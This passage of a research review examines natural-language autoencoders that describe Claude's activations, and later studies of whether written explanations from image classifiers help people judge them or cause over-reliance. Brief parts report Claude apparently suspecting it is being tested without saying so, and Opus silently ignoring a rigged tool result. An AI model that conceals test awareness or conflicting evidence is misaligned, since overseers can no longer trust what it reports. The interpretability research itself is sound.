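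The geometry helps explain this. The reconstruction from the original description was about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but nearly at right angles to the existing error, so the altered copies were on average only 0.06 degrees further from the true activation. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, added 1.78 degrees to the error. Rewording a description therefore increased the error much more than changing a fact did, as in the fourth line of the invented example above.

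Some evidence suggests that the reconstructor is at least slightly sensitive to truth. The original won 60.2% of comparisons when the change made the claim false, but only 48% to 51% when the researcher swapped a word mechanically, without making sure that the new claim was false. The difference is small and uncertain.

The test also assumes that the original description is true, which may make the NLA look worse than it is. In the experiment on false summaries, over 90% of the claims by a similar NLA for the same model were implausible. If the original claim was already false, changing it only replaces one falsehood with another, and even a reconstructor that favored true descriptions would not favor either one. It would be better to start with claims that someone had checked against the conversation. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model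 was doing.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The best evidence that NLA descriptions capture something the model uses comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model usually followed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

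To test this, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team subtracted one from the other. They then added this difference, Δ, to the model's real activation *h* at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The team estimates the success rate at roughly 50%, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

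Steering with a vector half as long as the activation is a strong intervention, which may explain the odd lines. A gentler test replaces the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The description may therefore have been adequate for Haiku, while in Opus the plan may be spread over other layers or tokens.

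Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. To try to rule this out, the team asked Opus for a random odd number, but with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. In the descriptions generated from its activations, even numbers earned a reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered the model with the difference. This increased odd answers more than a random push of the same kind did, although the edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer. The team concludes that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

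Šekrst and Geld favour a weaker reading. They argue that the push carries the meaning of the edited text, so Opus may be reacting much as it would if the prompt had said that even numbers lose points. In that case, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that the activation was a belief. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

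The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, because a random push is too weak a control. A better control would be to apply the same push to a prompt that asks for an even number and contains no reward formula. If the model started giving odd numbers, the push would be working as an instruction, since there would be no belief about a reward for it to change. The original effect also depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used Claude's public interface.

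One of the NLA's claims about the model's processing did pass an independent test. Researchers prompted Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before Opus used the tool and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

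Such checks are hardest where people most want to use NLAs. The descriptions sometimes suggest that Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. These suggestions became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activation only encoded how artificial a prompt looks. Nobody has an independent record of what the model believed, so the claim that it suspected a test remains unconfirmed.

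### A test for explainers of image classifiers

The objection is stronger for WeNLEX, the chest X-ray explainer. Its training rewards sentence vectors from which an image generator can recover the classifier's features. Suppose the explainer writes "opacity in the left lung" whenever the opacity is in the right lung, and vice versa. The generator trains with the explainer, so it can learn to put the opacity on the correct side. The features and the diagnosis would then match even though every sentence named the wrong side. The clinicians' 35 example sentences wouldn't prevent this, because they only make the text sound like a clinician's.

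Explainers of image classifiers have one advantage over NLAs. A radiologist can see which lung is affected, and a researcher can edit the picture and measure the classifier's response. Researchers can therefore test separately whether a sentence identifies the features, whether it is true of the picture and whether it names what the classifier used.

Suppose a bird classifier labels a photograph "heron" mainly because of the wetland behind the bird. Two explanations differ only in the reason they give:

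| Explanation | Could identify the features | True of the photograph | Names what drove the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heron, because of the wetland behind it | yes | yes | yes |
| A heron, because of its long neck | yes | yes | no |
| A heron, because of its red legs | yes | no | no |

A reconstructor might do equally well with all three explanations. Comparing them with the photograph would rule out the third, which gets the colour of the legs wrong. To distinguish between the other two, a researcher could replace the wetland with a plain background in one copy of the photograph and shorten the neck in another. If the score for "heron" fell sharply only when the wetland was removed, the first explanation would be the right one.

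Šekrst and Geld propose a less demanding test that needs only the NLA. A researcher edits one clause about an activation's role and rebuilds the activation. If the result doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour fits the clause. The first step is a good way to screen out clauses that the score doesn't support. In the second, the edit may act as an instruction, a weakness they also find in the reward experiment. Editing the photograph avoids this problem because the change doesn't use the explanation's words.

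Training could also reward true descriptions directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests adding a loss that requires a true description to score higher than a closely matched false one. Hendricks and colleagues used a very similar ranking loss in 2018 to train their phrase critic on altered bird captions. Both approaches share a practical difficulty, since an altered claim is not always false. A judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the NLA descriptions with one altered claim.

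*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a simpler reward. After the usual 500 rounds of training, the researchers added 50 rounds in which a language model acted as a judge, rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate. Most of the NLA's other abilities did not suffer, but it became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the model. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. An NLA trained this way also learns to make only claims that the judge can check, which for an image explainer would be claims about what is visible in the picture. Claims about what drove the label would need a different reward, based on influence scores or on the classifier's response to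 edited pictures.

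## Do readers judge a classifier better with written explanations?

Someone who wants only a justification can accept most of the criticism of explainer networks. A sentence about a western grebe's red eye would be useful if it helped people accept the classifier's right labels and reject its wrong ones, even if it reveals nothing about what happened inside the classifier. Researchers can test this with readers, without looking inside the classifier.

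### Liking, trusting and judging

Readers may like an explanation, trust the system more because of it, or become better at judging when the system is wrong, and one of these can happen without the others. Many studies don't measure the third. The bird watchers who ranked the 2016 sentences gave only their preferences. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists each read six reports from a skin cancer system and rated qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) relies on people's own reports of how well they understood a system and how much they trusted it. Rio-Torto and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could identify the diagnosis from WeNLEX's text, but that doesn't show whether a doctor would notice a wrong diagnosis.

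Trust and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 100 X-rays and gets 60 right. One group of doctors sees only the labels, and another also reads a sentence explaining each label.

| Invented results | Label only | Label and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Right labels accepted, out of 60 | 48 | 51 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 40 | 16 | 28 |
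| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 48 + 24 = 72 | 51 + 12 = 63 |

With the sentences, the doctors accept three more right labels but also twelve more wrong ones, so they trust the classifier more but judge it worse. Researchers call this over-reliance. It can be hard to spot when the classifier is nearly always right. If 95 of the 100 labels were right and the doctors accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, the sentences would raise correct judgements from 79 to about 82, even though the doctors would miss more of the classifier's mistakes.

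In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that used photographs and specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate overall, but by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right.

### Testing the bird sentences on birders

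In *Generating visual explanations with natural language*, Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues (2021) combined the sentence writer with the phrase critic and reported that the explanations can help people decide whether to accept or reject an AI decision. The abstract gives no figure for the effect and does not report it separately for right and wrong decisions.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) later tested sentences from this bird explainer in more detail in *Imperfections of XAI*. They recruited 136 people with some interest in birds or nature and used a short test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person named the species in 12 photographs, then saw the classifier's label with an explanation and answered again. About half read sentences as explanations, and the others saw three similar photographs. The researchers chose the examples so that the label was right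 for six birds and wrong for six, and the explanation was correct for three birds in each group.

An explanation counted as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the classifier had named. For example, one that said a cerulean warbler has a grey head was incorrect. If the classifier named the wrong species, an explanation could therefore count as correct without fitting the bird in the photograph.

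The table shows the results for people who read sentences. The last two columns come from *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same experiment. Each range covers the results for correct and incorrect sentences.

| Readers | First answer right | Final answer right | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice |
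|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 non-experts | 6% | 46% | 86–89% | 0–5% |
| 41 experts | 48% | 57% | 43–50% | 40–49% |

The non-experts improved a lot, but mostly by copying the classifier, which was right half the time. They almost never kept a right answer when the classifier gave a different one, though there were very few such cases because only about 21 of their 336 first answers were right. The experts did better than the classifier, but they also gave up more than half of their right answers when its advice was wrong.

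Readers resisted wrong advice about as often whether the sentence was correct or not. The similar photographs had a clearer effect. When the advice was wrong, experts kept their own right answer 57% of the time if at least one photograph did not match the predicted species, but 29% if they all matched. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people notice a mismatch between pictures more easily than a false detail in a sentence.

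Nobody in this experiment saw the label without an explanation, so the improvement may have come entirely from the label. The experiment therefore cannot confirm the claim in the 2021 paper.

### Right and wrong explanations of chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of written explanations for an image classifier, and it includes the missing comparison. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists each examined 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

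Each participant saw 20 cases in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a sentence, or both. The order was random. The researchers presented the conditions as four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. They selected cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. The best fifth of participants earned double pay.

Three radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and separately rated, from 1 to 7, how much of its explanation was factually correct. This made it possible to study cases where the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was true, or the reverse. The ratings did not measure whether the explanation accurately described how the classifier reached its suggestion.

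Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who read only a sentence were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the finding was wrong but its explanation was relatively correct, a sentence made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

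The same tendency to agree also helped people who read sentences. When the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw heat maps. Overall, people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they read a sentence, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

The participants' preferences did not reflect this problem. On average, they ranked the model with sentences first and the one with heat maps last. They also estimated that the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the sentence model, although both used the same classifier.

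These results are fairly strong evidence that written explanations can cause over-reliance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment also took place online, where a wrong answer could not harm a patient.

### Skin diseases, lay people and doctors

A larger experiment from 2026 suggests that the effect depends on who is reading. Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors with an AI system for skin diseases. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either with no explanation or with similar images, a heat map or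 text from a large language model.

All types of explanation made lay people more accurate, but according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, this was largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's text was especially persuasive, improving their accuracy when the AI was right and reducing it when the AI was wrong. Experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

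However, doctors also deferred to the AI, and they did so more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The effect was particularly strong when the language model's explanation came first. It may therefore help to have doctors write down a diagnosis before they read the AI's. The bird experiment suggests that this is not enough for beginners, because its non-experts always answered first and still adopted nearly all of the classifier's suggestions.

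### Why a wrong sentence can persuade

People can over-rely on an AI system even when it gives no reasons, and a written explanation adds to this already strong tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

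Readers may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining the explanation itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with this result. When the AI in that experiment was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

The way explainers work makes their mistakes harder to detect. Like the bird explainer, the X-ray explainer received the predicted label as an input, so it also wrote in support of wrong labels. It had learned from radiologists' reports, and a doctor may take a real shadow with another cause as confirmation of pneumonia, much as a novice might believe the albatross was a wren because of its long beak.

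This is a problem for methods such as the phrase critic, which remove false details from explanations. Readers who notice a false detail can suspect that the label is wrong too, so correcting the details but not a wrong label could make the mistake more convincing. The X-ray results support this concern, since more accurate explanations of wrong findings made people's judgements worse.

A similar trade-off appeared when 46 physicians used a language model to answer medical questions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when it included a citation and 34% of the time when it did not. But physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it included a citation and 92% of the time when it did not. Answers with and without citations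 may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain all of these differences. The physicians' overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

The evidence that fluent or confident wording causes over-reliance is weaker. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust sentences because they are assertive and sound human. Morrison and colleagues tested assertiveness by adding words such as "definitely" to some sentences about birds and "might be" to others, and found no significant effect on reliance. The review of clinical reasoning calls it plausible that fluent language increases over-reliance, but found no study that tested this directly.

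### When text seems to help

In the X-ray experiment, text was most useful together with a heat map. The benefit appeared when correct findings had relatively good explanations and wrong findings had poor ones. In these cases, people who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than people with only text. This advantage remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One likely reason is that doctors can learn what to look for from the text and use the heat map to check whether the AI relied on a sensible part of the image.

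Users of a bird identification app had a similar preference in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022). They tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird to those that only listed the parts, and some thought the boxes would help them spot the AI's mistakes. This was an interview study, so it did not test whether the boxes helped.

The wider medical evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, mentions a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians' opinions of explanations often don't match how the explanations affect their diagnoses. It also found that most studies of medical images had tested heat maps and similar methods, so there is less evidence about written explanations.

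*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts only three experiments that directly varied whether explanations were correct. All three compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones and used images, which people can often judge for themselves even when the explanation is poor.

The bird and X-ray experiments measured whether explanations were factually correct, not whether they described what the classifier had used, so they can't show whether faithful explanations would help readers more. The heron classifier, for example, relied on the wetland behind the bird. A sentence about the heron's long neck and one about the wetland would both be true, but only the one about the wetland would give readers reason to doubt the label "heron" on a goose in a wetland. Researchers could test this by showing each sentence to a different group and comparing how often the groups caught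 the classifier's later mistakes.
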